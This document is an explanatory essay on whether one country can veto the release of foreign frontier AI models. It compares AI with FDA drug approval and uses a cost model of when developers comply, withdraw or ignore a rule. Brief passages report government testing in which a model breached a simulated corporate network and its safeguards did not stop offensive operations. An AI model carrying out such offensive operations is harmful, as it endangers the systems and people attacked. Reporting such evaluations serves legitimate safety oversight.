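# Market access and the reach of one country's veto over frontier AI models

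## What is a release veto, and what gives it force?

A release veto is a government's legal power to forbid, delay or reverse the release of a product. Governments have long held this power over medicines and aircraft. Since 2023, researchers and legislators have debated whether to extend it to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers in the United States and China build most of these models. People use them almost everywhere, so most governments that might want to refuse a model would be refusing a foreign company's product, which the company may deliver over the internet or publish for anyone to download.

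Even the United States has no law that creates such a veto for AI, though several are in draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. The revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

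### Required testing and the power to refuse

The fullest form of release veto is approval regulation. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define this as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides in this way whether companies may sell new drugs.

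In aircraft certification, as *Certified Safe* (2024) describes it, a manufacturer brings a design to the US Federal Aviation Administration, and the two work out tests on prototypes, including load tests on the ground and flights in a wide range of conditions. The manufacturer may produce and sell the design only after the agency has verified the results. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar sequence for AI, except that a developer planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computation would need one authorisation before training and another before deployment.

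Testing and veto support each other, because a firm must run the tests the regulator specifies before it can proceed, and the results give the regulator evidence for its decision. Carpenter and Ezell add that a regulator usually sets a higher bar for release than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more. A firm with further products on the way also has reason to keep the regulator's good opinion. The power continues after approval, since a drug regulator can later remove a product from the market. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill of July 2026 that concerns only this later stage. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems.

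Several other kinds of rule look like approval regulation but leave the decision to release with the company.

- **Registration** tells a government which companies are doing the regulated work. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, which *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act* summarises, would have made developers register once they had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. It also included audits and an emergency power, but no routine approval.
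- **Disclosure** makes a company publish or report what it knows. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to report their safety standards and catastrophic risks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025).
- **Liability** works after the harm. The same briefing describes a Senate bill that would class AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue their developers and deployers.

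Inspection also differs from approval regulation. The FDA inspects food, but sellers generally do not need its permission before they put a new food on sale, as Carpenter (2024) points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the argument he later developed with Ezell. Some checks before sale are not approval regulation either. The EU AI Act requires an assessment of whether certain high-risk uses conform to standards, which Carpenter and Ezell treat as another way of regulating entry to a market.

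Outside the two producing countries, governments have mostly set up testing without aQveto. Schwab and colleagues mapped the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Almost none of the evaluation bodies they found had the power to act on their own findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

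### The conditions for approval regulation

Carpenter and Ezell derive their conditions from medicine. The regulator needs an identifiable product, which for drugs is the molecule, and identifiable firms that make it. It needs tests that can detect and measure the risks. It must be able to observe whether a firm is developing a product and whether the firm has run the tests. The industry must also be small enough, and have enough professional and social institutions around it, for all this to be practical.

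Frontier AI meets these conditions unevenly. The main developers are well known, but a model is less stable than a drug molecule, because anyone who can adjust its parameters or build software around it may change what it can do and therefore its risk. Drug regulators also have long experience with harms such as liver damage, while some of the harms people fear from AI have never occurred, so their probability is hard to estimate. Carpenter and Ezell stress that these difficulties do not prove that the conditions can't be met. They expect better tests and experience with lighter rules to reduce some of the difficulties.

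Enforceability matters most for a national veto. A regulator must be able to detect that a company is developing or releasing an unapproved product, and it must have an organisation it can punish. Detection may be easier than it sounds, since training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice. But detection and punishment are both harder across a border. An organisation in a country with weaker rules may build its own laboratory, perhaps with its government's backing. Lighter rules may also draw laboratories and data centres away from stricter countries. Carpenter and Ezell list such foreign activity among the things that can undermine domestic approval regulation. They think common minimum rules would matter far more for AI than for medicines, because the risks of a general-purpose model can spread so widely.

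This argument is structural, and they do not estimate how much development would move. Their history of drug regulation includes a counterexample, in which European regulators moved towards stricter American practice. Still, the basic difficulty does not depend on companies relocating, because for most governments the developer is already abroad.

### Home-country control and host-country control

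A government can have power over a developer for two separate reasons. It has home-country control when the company, its staff or its computers are in the country. For example, a government can order a toy factory on its own soil to stop making a dangerous toy, which also stops exports. It has host-country control when a foreign developer wants to serve customers in the country. If the toy is made abroad, the government can forbid shops to stock it. The manufacturer then loses those sales and may redesign the toy to win them back, or may keep selling it everywhere else.

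Home-country control over frontier models belongs almost entirely to the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call them "producer states" and put their joint share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about ninety per cent. A producer state's orders can affect users far outside its territory, as in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Every other government has to deal with models from companies it "cannot license or tax", in the words of Schwab and colleagues. France and Canada are partial exceptions. France is home to Mistral AI and Canada to Cohere, which both train general-purpose models, but their estimated computing power puts them below Schwab and colleagues' frontier threshold.

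The two kinds of control can also overlap. A company may have its headquarters in one country, a data centre in another and its users in a third. According to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), all three governments may claim jurisdiction over the same facility. Whether a claim gives a government control depends on that government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. A country that hosts a foreign developer's servers therefore has some home-country control, though perhaps only over the machines inside its borders.

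A host country can easily write a law that covers foreign AI providers, but the law may have no force over them. California's AI laws apply according to where the user is, regardless of where the company is registered or headquartered. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) cites one that covers any AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly users. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a domestic regulator can bind a foreign provider only while that provider sells into the territory or operates there.

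In practice, a host country has market-access leverage, the power to influence a firm by controlling whether it may sell in a market it values. The strength of that leverage varies with the market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that companies might leave the United Kingdom rather than meet requirements they do not already satisfy elsewhere, and considers the larger EU market more likely to change what they do. The same statute could therefore lead a developer to comply in the EU but withdraw from the UK.

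### How a model reaches its users

A veto also depends on what the developer can still take back, and that varies with the form of release.

In a restricted preview, the developer gives a few chosen users access to the model but keeps its weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour, to itself. The developer knows who the users are and can close their accounts, but it cannot undo what they have already done with the model, which may be considerable. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic reported that its top model, while still in preview, had found serious security holes in all the major browsers and operating systems without human help. A law therefore has to settle whether a preview counts as a release. The SAFE AI Act draft would have government evaluators test models earlier still, before a company deploys them even internally, according to Hashim and colleagues.

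A hosted model is open to a much wider public, through an app or a programming interface (API), but the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. Those servers produce every answer, so the developer can refuse the next request. It can cut off one account, one country or everybody. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that providers of general-purpose models keep access to the core components and can control what they have released. Cutting off a single country is harder than cutting off everybody, because the developer has to work out where each user is.

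The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. *Certified Safe* argues that having the weights is functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without the expense. The developer can shut down its hosted version, take down the download page and keep its next model closed, but the copies other people have made will still work.

Some models are released before their weights are published, and a veto in that interval can still stop the weights from coming out. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the publication of its weights for 27 July at the latest. On 23 July, British and American government testers published a joint assessment, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. The model had broken completely through a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards had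 not stopped it from attempting offensive operations. The weights could still be withheld for a few more days, but Moonshot is based in China, and neither testing body's government had home-country control over it.

### What "binding" means

Whether a national veto counts as binding depends on whose conduct it must change, and where. There are three possible answers to that question, and a veto may be binding under one but not another.

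The least demanding aim of a veto is to keep the model from the country's residents. For a hosted model, the developer has to stop serving people there, or local intermediaries such as network operators have to block it. Nothing has to change abroad. Success is a matter of degree, measured by leakage, the share of use or revenue that continues in the country after the government forbids access. Open weights make even this aim difficult, because the government then has to change the behavior of the residents who might download a copy.

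A veto could also change the model worldwide if the developer alters it to win approval in one country and then supplies the altered version everywhere. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, after the spread of EU rules beyond the Union. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected it for some AI products, chiefly where the EU market is too large to abandon and separate versions are expensive to maintain. Schwab and colleagues describe a later dispute over whether it holds for AI models. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and attach more documentation for European customers, which costs little. The other replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a version for each market would be costly. The first side concedes that frontier models may be an exception. If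 that side is right about other models, developers could comply fully with a government's rules without changing the model.

Preventing release anywhere is far more demanding, because the developer must withhold the model from every user in every country. A home government can order this. A host government would have to threaten to bar all of the developer's products from its market unless the developer withheld the model worldwide, and the threat would work only if the developer valued that market more than what the model could earn elsewhere. Even a home government's order binds only the companies within its reach. If a rival abroad releases a model with the same abilities, the capability becomes available despite the veto. Preventing that would require developers under other governments to withhold such models too.

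## Why can a drug regulator bind foreign manufacturers?

Medicines are the best-established case of host-country control. The FDA has no power to close a factory in India, but Indian manufacturers run the tests it specifies, send it their records and let its inspectors in. They accept this because they want revenue from American sales, and because a drug has to pass several checkpoints before an American patient can take it.

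### From the clinical trial to the pharmacy

Suppose a Swiss company has developed a new drug and plans to make it at a plant in India. It may run clinical trials in several countries, but it designs them all with American requirements in mind because it needs data that the FDA will accept. The FDA also checks how researchers produced the data. According to the FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the agency carried out more than 590 inspections and remote assessments of trial sponsors, contractors, investigators and ethics boards in 2025.

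The company then submits an application with the trial results and manufacturing details, including the plants it will use. The FDA can inspect those plants, ask for their records or rely on an earlier inspection. In the fiscal year ending in September 2025, 103 of the FDA's 156 inspections to support application decisions were abroad, according to its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*.

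The FDA can hold up an otherwise sound drug because of concerns about the plant that makes it. The agency's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* covers nearly 10,000 applications and supplements that required a plant assessment. By May 2026 the FDA had declined to approve 28 per cent of them as submitted. It declined 12 per cent of the total because of concerns about a plant.

Every plant that makes drugs for sale in the United States must also register with the FDA and list its products. About 60 per cent of the sites making human drugs are abroad, if producers of medical gases such as oxygen are excluded. This share comes from an FDA catalogue of 5,953 sites, 57 per cent of them in the United States, where nearly 1,700 sites produce medical gases. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported a similar figure for September 2023, when 58 per cent of registered establishments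 were abroad. The full register, which includes makers of veterinary drugs and medical gases, held 4,816 foreign and 8,895 domestic establishments in September 2025.

FDA inspectors keep visiting plants after approval. In fiscal 2025 they made 1,248 inspections of manufacturing quality, 546 of them abroad. The agency also accepted 393 inspections by foreign regulators, all of plants in the European Union and the United Kingdom, which frees its own staff for riskier sites elsewhere. Staffing is a constraint, and GAO still lists as open its recommendation that the FDA address the loss of inspectors. In March 2026 the agency replied that it was hiring.

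The FDA can keep a foreign plant's products out of the American market without entering the plant. If the managers ignore a request for records, the agency can put the plant on an import alert. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that an alert lets border staff detain products without physically examining them. In 2025 the FDA added 76 firms to import alerts over manufacturing quality. It based 55 of those decisions on records, a firm's failure to supply them, or product tests.

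For other shipments, FDA staff compare the importer's declaration with the agency's databases. They refuse drugs that appear unapproved, adulterated or misbranded, according to the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology. The FDA made decisions on 75 million lines of imports in 2025, up from 58 million the year before, although that total covers everything it regulates, including food.

Exclusion is a less credible threat when the country needs the plant's drugs, because shutting the plant out may hurt the country's own patients. ITIF's *Testimony to the Special Committee on Aging Regarding Foreign Ownership and Control* (2026) recounts how American drug production has been moving offshore for decades. The news organisation ProPublica found that the FDA had let more than 20 banned foreign factories keep sending certain drugs to the United States. It counted more than 150 exempted products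 since 2013, most of them from Indian factories where inspectors had found problems such as contamination and falsified records.

Wholesalers, pharmacies and health systems can still stop a drug once it is in the country. Federal law requires wholesalers and pharmacies to trace prescription drugs through the supply chain. Health systems use the FDA's product listings for electronic prescribing, patient records and reimbursement, so a drug without a listing is hard to prescribe or bill for. In 2025 the FDA deactivated more than 10,900 listings because companies had not updated them or had linked them to unregistered plants.

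Insurers also act as a check, because they generally pay only for products on their list of covered drugs, and only when a licensed professional provides the care. Carpenter and Ezell therefore treat the insurance market as a de facto regulator of illegal products. Doctors and insurers can also turn down a drug that the FDA has approved, and the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes them as a second line of defence when official review has been too lax. All these gatekeepers work inside the United States and answer to its laws, so the government can cut a foreign manufacturer off from its customers there without any power over the manufacturer.

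### What the American market is worth

The Swiss company goes through all this because the United States is by far the largest drug market. The table gives estimates from IQVIA (2026), which collects drug sales data; *The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures* (2026) by EFPIA, the European industry's trade federation; and *Measuring the Pull-Side Innovation Burden for Pharmaceutical Drugs by OECD Country* by Murphy, a US government economist. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China.

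| Source | What it covers | US share | Next largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQVIA | All drugs, worldwide, 2025 | 53% | Europe, 24% |
| EFPIA | Medicines launched 2020–2024, worldwide | 74.1% | Five largest European markets, 15.6% |
| Murphy | All drugs, OECD countries, 2020–2025 | 62.6% | Japan, 6.3% |
| Murphy | Innovative drugs launched 2020–2025, OECD countries | 79.9% | Japan, 5.5% |

The American share is highest for new drugs, which are the ones waiting for approval. Murphy's figures may overstate that share because they leave out the rebates that manufacturers pay after a sale, which are thought to be larger in the United States. When he cut American revenue by 37.7 per cent to allow for rebates and left other countries' revenue unchanged, the American share for new innovative drugs fell to 71.2 per cent, still about nine times Japan's.

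Higher American prices explain much of the gap. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Savings from MFN Drug Pricing Policy* (2026) cites a government estimate that Americans pay about three times as much for brand-name drugs as people in comparable countries, even after rebates. America's share of profits could therefore be higher than its share of revenue, but there is no good measurement of it. CSIS's *Securing the Future of the U.S. Biopharmaceutical Industry* reports that the Trump administration, in arguing that other countries should pay more, puts the profit share at roughly 75 per cent.

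Few other regulators have nearly this much leverage. In Murphy's data, the United Kingdom accounts for about 2 per cent of revenue from new innovative drugs, and the EU countries he covers together account for about 10 per cent. A company could lose the British market with little effect on its revenue, but if it lost the American market, it might never recover the cost of developing the drug.

### Why companies keep cooperating

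Carpenter and Ezell argue that a company with a profitable drug already on sale still has strong reasons to cooperate with the FDA, because patents make the newest drugs the most profitable. As the patents on its older drugs run out, the company's income comes to depend on drugs that the FDA has not yet approved. A good reputation with the agency makes approval more likely and may also make it faster.

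Regulatory delay reduces the time a company has to sell a medicine under patent. According to EFPIA, a medicine reaches the market 12 to 13 years after a company first makes the active substance, while a patent lasts 20 years. A company that files its patent early may therefore have only seven or eight years of protected sales left, though Europe allows an extension of up to five years.

A company that neglects the factory making one of its existing drugs can also delay the approval of a new drug made there. In more than half of the cases where the FDA held back an application because of a plant, the plant already had serious violations, or suspected ones, on its record.

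Patents explain less about generic manufacturers, whose products compete on price. But these manufacturers also have to keep seeking approvals from the FDA. Generics made up 85 per cent of the approvals the FDA counted over the ten years to 2025.

Companies cooperate less with a regulator once it has approved their product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose manufacturers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, they had completed 26. The AI Now Institute likewise found that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly after a product enters the market.

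### How unapproved drugs get in

Some sellers never seek approval, and their products can enter easily, as the recent demand for weight-loss drugs has shown. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, an advocacy group, compared FDA import records with the register of plants for its *Prescription Drug Freight Fraud, June 2026 report* (2026). For March and April 2026, it found 837 shipments of semaglutide and tirzepatide, the active ingredients of the best-known weight-loss drugs, and classed 86 of them, about a tenth, as illegitimate.

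The group says the FDA refused just over 1 per cent of illegitimate shipments, but its own count of two refusals among 32 semaglutide shipments would make the share at least 2 per cent. On either figure, almost everything the group considered illegitimate got through. The group classified shipments largely by registration records, so its count does not show that all these drugs were fake or harmful.

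Since September 2025, FDA staff have been able to detain foreign shipments of these ingredients automatically unless the manufacturer is on a "green list" of firms the agency has reviewed. The Partnership for Safe Medicines compared two periods and found that illegitimate shipments openly declared as raw ingredients fell from 25 to 4, but the total number of illegitimate shipments rose from 71 to 86. The group suspects that importers had started to describe the same goods as finished drugs or file them under vaguer customs codes. FDA inspectors also found that one manufacturer on the green list had been buying semaglutide from unauthorised suppliers and relabelling it as its own. The agency sent the manufacturer a warning letter in May 2026 and later took it off the list.

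Some of the imports have no approved version. Retatrutide, an experimental obesity drug from Eli Lilly, was still in clinical trials when the Partnership for Safe Medicines found six shipments of it from manufacturers the group considered unregistered. Five of the shipments entered the country. This is only weak evidence of a black market, since companies can lawfully import experimental drugs for trials. ITIF also describes a grey market in Chinese peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people buy for weight loss or muscle growth.

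Drugs sometimes get around FDA controls through licensed professionals. Pharmacists may lawfully mix, or "compound", a drug for an individual patient, and the FDA does not review compounded drugs before sale. The Partnership for Safe Medicines' *FDA Fishy Freight Report* (2025) identified more than 120 kilograms of tirzepatide in imports between March and August 2025 that came from unregistered facilities and was marked for compounding. That year the FDA also sent warning letters to 58 telehealth companies whose advertising falsely implied that it had approved their compounded products.

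People can also order medicines from foreign websites without a local pharmacist or insurer seeing the product. The FDA sent 37 warning letters to operators of illegal online pharmacies in 2025. That number reflects the agency's effort more than the size of the trade, which is much harder to measure than commercial freight.

### How American standards spread

American drug regulation became stricter over time. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government remove bad drugs only after they had gone on sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress also required proof that a drug worked.

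European drug regulators were more lenient than the American one for a long time. Carpenter and Ezell write that they accepted cheaper trials that looked at fewer benefits and risks, let companies summarise their data instead of reporting it in full, and had lower standards for approval. Europe has since moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider European drug regulation the stricter of the two. This runs against the common worry that companies will favour the lenient regulator and the strict one will have to relax its rules.

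Carpenter and Ezell report which way the standards moved but do not isolate the cause. The size of the American market is one plausible explanation, since a company that has already paid for full American trials has little to gain from weaker rules in Europe. But pharmacology and statistics also improved over these decades, and European regulators may have raised their standards partly because better trials had become possible.

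Harmonisation then made it cheaper to satisfy several regulators at once. The International Council for Harmonisation, in which drug regulators and the industry agree on technical standards, issued a new version of its guideline on clinical trials in 2025. The FDA, which contributed to the guideline, describes it as a unified standard meant to help member countries accept each other's trial data. The Swiss company can use the same trials to apply in several countries, but each regulator can still refuse approval.

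This probably helps small countries most. A company is unlikely to run separate trials for a market worth 1 or 2 per cent of its revenue, but it may well send that country's regulator a file it has already prepared. Regulators also share inspection work. In 2025 the FDA gave its foreign counterparts 409 inspection and compliance documents and processed 8,705 electronic certificates for drugs exported from the United States. Carpenter and Ezell argue, however, that if every country follows the same rules, regulators have fewer chances to learn from each other's experiments.

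### Market size, borders and gatekeepers

Foreign companies pay for trials and open their plants to inspection because the American market is large, and this part of the FDA's power does not depend on stopping all smuggling. Smuggled semaglutide has not freed established drug companies from the approval process, because they still need approval to sell openly through pharmacies and insurers. But a large market with high prices also makes smuggling profitable.

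Physical borders matter most with sellers who do not want approval. An unregistered laboratory has no pending application and no reputation with the FDA to protect, so the agency has to intercept its goods, and often fails. But a physical shipment still has to arrive somewhere with a customs declaration, which gives inspectors a chance to stop it and investigators a record to follow.

Pharmacists, doctors and insurers limit how many patients receive unapproved drugs that get past the regulator. Someone whose insurance covers the approved drug has little reason to buy an unapproved version. This protection is weaker when patients pay for their own drugs, or when the professional they consult earns money from the unapproved product.

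A foreign AI model used over the internet does not pass through a port. In 2024 the AI Now Institute found that AI companies faced no check on market entry comparable to the FDA's. Carpenter and Ezell wrote the same year that professional standards and liability rules for AI were still at an early stage. A government that refuses such a model therefore has to rely mainly on how much the developer wants access to the country's market, unless it can find substitutes for customs officers and pharmacists.

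## When does an AI developer comply, withdraw or ignore the rule?

A developer that needs a country's approval can apply for it, stop serving the country, or keep operating there without it. The choice depends on how much the country is worth to the developer, how likely approval is and how expensive the regulator's demands are. A simple model of how these factors interact assumes that the developer cares only about profit, which leaves out reputation, politics and any safety concerns of its own.

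### A model of the decision

Suppose the developer expects to earn revenue of R in the country and puts the chance of approval at q. It has to pay for compliance before it applies, because the regulator will judge the product it actually intends to sell. It can build a separate version for that country, at a cost of S, or change the product for everyone, at a cost of G. G includes any sales it loses elsewhere because customers dislike the change. The developer will choose the cheaper option, written min(S, G). If a refusal leaves it with no revenue in the country, applying is worth, on average:

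qR − min(S, G)

A developer that ignores the rule loses some customers but keeps others, who may hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) or pay through a foreign office. It keeps a share λ (the Greek letter lambda) of its revenue, which is leakage measured in money. It also faces an expected penalty F, the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Applying is better than ignoring the rule if:

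qR − min(S, G) > λR − F

Withdrawing earns nothing and costs nothing, so the developer will apply only if the left-hand side is also above zero.

The table shows three cases with invented numbers, which could stand for millions of dollars. In all three, approval is certain (q = 1) and there is no penalty (F = 0).

| Invented case | R | S | G | λ | Comply everywhere | Separate version | Ignore the rule |
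|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, cheap compliance | 30 | 8 | 5 | 0.1 | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| Hosted model, expensive compliance | 30 | impossible | 40 | 0.1 | −10 | – | 3 |
| Open-weight model | 2 | impossible | 5 | 0.9 | −3 | – | 1.8 |

When compliance is cheap, the developer changes its product everywhere, because a separate version would cost 3 more. Customers in other countries then get the altered product even though their governments never asked for it.

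When compliance is expensive, it costs more than the market is worth. The developer ignores the rule and keeps 3. If the expected penalty rises above 3, it withdraws instead, but no penalty will make it comply.

The open-weight developer gives its main product away and earns only a little in the country, perhaps from support contracts. It would keep most of that income even without approval. A separate version for the country would be pointless because people there could download the one meant for everyone else. The developer would lose 3 by complying, so it ignores the rule and keeps 1.8.

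### How much a regulator can ask for

Rearranging the inequality gives the most that a developer will spend on compliance when its alternative is to ignore the rule:

(q − λ)R + F

This measures the regulator's market-access leverage, which is 27 for the hosted models in the table and 0.2 for the open-weight model. The open-weight developer has less to lose mainly because its revenue is smaller, but also because it would keep nine-tenths of it anyway.

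Larger fines increase the regulator's leverage only until F reaches λR. Above that, the developer would rather leave than ignore the rule, so raising the fine further makes no difference. With unlimited fines, a regulator could get the hosted developer to spend up to 30. It could get the open-weight developer to spend only up to 2, which is less than the 5 that compliance costs.

Uncertainty about approval also weakens the regulator. If the hosted developer with low compliance costs thinks its chance of approval is 50 per cent, applying is worth 10 instead of 25. It does better to ignore the rule if it thinks the chance is below about 27 per cent. A regulator that seems almost certain to refuse will therefore receive few applications and learn little from the tests it could have required.

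A slow review has a similar effect, because developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic released three versions of its Claude Fable model between June and November 2026. If a model would sell for a year and the review takes up the first six months, the developer loses half its revenue from the country. In the cheap-compliance case, R falls from 30 to 15 and the value of applying falls from 25 to 10.

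A demand to withhold a new model worldwide makes G very high. If the model would earn 70 elsewhere, G is at least 70, so a developer whose products earn 30 in the country will withdraw from it.

### The conditions for a Brussels effect

In the model, one country's rules change a product worldwide when G is lower than S and compliance is worth paying for. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect", set out five conditions for this to happen.

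- **Market size.** The market must be valuable enough that companies will adapt to stay in it.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The government needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them.
- **Stringency.** Its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, or companies would have nothing to change abroad.
- **Inelastic targets.** Companies must be unable to escape by moving whatever the rules apply to. A company can move its headquarters or its money, but it cannot move European consumers out of Europe.
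- **Non-divisibility.** It must be impractical or too expensive to make one product for the strict market and another for everyone else.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung adapted these conditions to the EU's proposed AI Act. They thought the EU's market was large enough. Multinational companies already served much of it, which they thought mattered because a company that sells only in Europe has no foreign product to change. They also expected the EU's rules to be especially strict and its regulators to be competent. They thought customers elsewhere might even prefer a product that met EU rules, seeing compliance as a sign of quality.

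Siegmann and Anderljung use inelasticity to describe demand. Compliance may make an AI product more expensive or less useful. If many European customers then stop buying it, the market shrinks and the company has less reason to stay. If customers outside Europe also stop buying it, the company has more reason to sell them a version that does not comply. Siegmann and Anderljung expected demand to be fairly inelastic for some of the affected products.

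Siegmann and Anderljung expected the cost of separate versions to vary most. It depends partly on how early in development the versions have to diverge. A company can add a notice to a chatbot's European website at the last minute. But if a rule affects the data used to train the model, the company may have to train and maintain two models. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking" and expected companies to avoid it by selling the compliant version more widely.

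### How the forecasts have held up

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecasts in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before the EU settled the text of the AI Act. They were most confident about products the Act classes as high-risk, which they estimated made up 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. They expected companies to also sell EU-compliant medical devices, legal technology and some systems for managing workers outside Europe. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and government services, where products already differ from country to country.

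Nobody can test that forecast yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, and the technical standards meant to help companies follow them had not appeared by September 2026, according to *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing for AI companies by the law firm Slaughter and May.

The evidence is mixed on whether other governments would copy the Act. Slaughter and May find similar features, such as tiers of risk and transparency duties, in a South Korean law and a Brazilian bill. Some US states have also passed or proposed laws on related subjects, including labelling AI content and the use of AI in recruitment. These similarities do not prove that legislators copied the EU, since governments may choose the same remedies independently.

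The US federal government, Britain and China have all taken a lighter approach. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought China was more likely than the United States to follow the EU, because it had borrowed from EU law before, though they expected it to leave out protections against the state's own use of AI.

They also thought the United States was unlikely to adopt stricter legislation than the EU. It has not done so yet, but the bills before Congress could change that. The approval requirement in Senator Schiff's bill would be stricter than the AI Act, which mostly leaves testing to the companies.

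Siegmann and Anderljung were more cautious about labels on AI-generated content, seeing only a "modest chance" that EU transparency rules would lead companies to add them in other countries too. Four years later, labelling became one of the clearest examples of the AI Act changing a frontier model worldwide.

### Claude's watermark

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies serving the EU to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. On 14 August, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the Act. Anthropic applied the watermark worldwide.

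A language model builds text one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. Claude might describe the weather as "grey" or "overcast", for example. Normally a random number settles the choice, whereas the watermark uses a secret key and the preceding few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether a long run of them fits the pattern.

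The watermark works poorly on short texts, which contain few word choices, and on facts or computer code, where often only one word is right. A complete rewrite of the text removes it.

For Anthropic, G seems to have been low. The company says that the watermark has a negligible effect on speed and adds nothing to the price. Its method is a version of one from Google DeepMind, which had tested watermarking on some Gemini traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings. But Anthropic did lose some goodwill. Slaughter and May report that people reacted angrily online, objecting that the watermark could affect the wording of Claude's answers.

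Anthropic says it did not limit the watermark to Europe because it has no "durable way to scope it by region" yet. It does not elaborate, but one difficulty may be that the AI Act can also apply when a system outside the EU produces content that people use inside it, and an American customer's location does not show where the text will be used.

Slaughter and May suggest that the decision may have had more to do with computing costs. Serving different versions of an AI model in different regions can take a lot of computing power, presumably because a company can't share all its machines among all its customers. Both explanations amount to a high S in the model, and neither requires Anthropic to have wanted European rules to apply elsewhere.

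Some evidence supports the law firm's explanation. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic was short of computing power at the time. Between July and September, it spent $5 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. A company in that position would be reluctant to set machines aside for one region.

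Google DeepMind's experiment, by contrast, suggests that running watermarked and unmarked versions side by side is feasible. Google watermarked some of its traffic and left the rest alone, at least for a test. The harder problem may be deciding which customers should get which version. However, Anthropic's systems may differ, and a temporary experiment is easier to run than a permanent regional service.

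The worldwide watermark may not last. Anthropic described it as global "at launch" and said it would keep evaluating other approaches, so it could limit the watermark to Europe if it found a cheap and reliable way to separate European use. So far, the company has extended the watermark to more models and services. By November, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed it on several models released before August, and on Claude models that customers use through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. It still applied in every region where Claude was available.

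Other developers have accepted the same duty in Europe. About 190 organisations had signed the EU's code of practice on marking and labelling AI content, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 82 that signed the part for companies providing AI systems. But signing does not commit a company to mark content outside the EU. OpenAI adopted Google's watermark for its images in May 2026, before the duty took effect, so some marking might have spread without the AI Act.

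Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast of a modest chance was therefore too low, at least for one large developer. They expected companies to keep visible tags elsewhere because removing them might look dishonest. Anthropic instead kept Claude's invisible watermark elsewhere because separating the regions was difficult.

A regulator using a release veto might ask for much more than a watermark. For instance, it might require the developer to remove a dangerous ability that paying customers also find useful. G would then include the business lost when customers left for a more capable rival. The watermark shows that a developer will make a cheap change worldwide, but it is weak evidence of what the same developer would do if compliance were expensive.

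### AI products withheld from Europe

Companies have sometimes responded to EU rules by keeping their products out of the EU. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. It launched Bard there in July, after making changes in response to questions from the Irish data protection authority. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. It brought them to European iPhones in the spring of 2025.

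When Meta published the weights of its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, its licence denied individuals living in the EU, and companies with their main place of business there, the rights to the models that could interpret images as well as text. The text-only models had no such restriction, and Europeans could still use products that others had built with the image models. Meta had earlier given the unpredictability of European regulation as its reason. It excluded Europeans again when it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

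The exclusion did not stop Europeans from obtaining the weights, so leakage could have been high, but it let Meta say that it was not offering the models in Europe. This fits the open-weight case in the table, except that Meta earns a great deal from European advertising and could not disregard an EU fine, as a developer with no business in Europe might. Since Meta earned little direct income from the models and faced a high expected penalty, withdrawing was the sensible choice.

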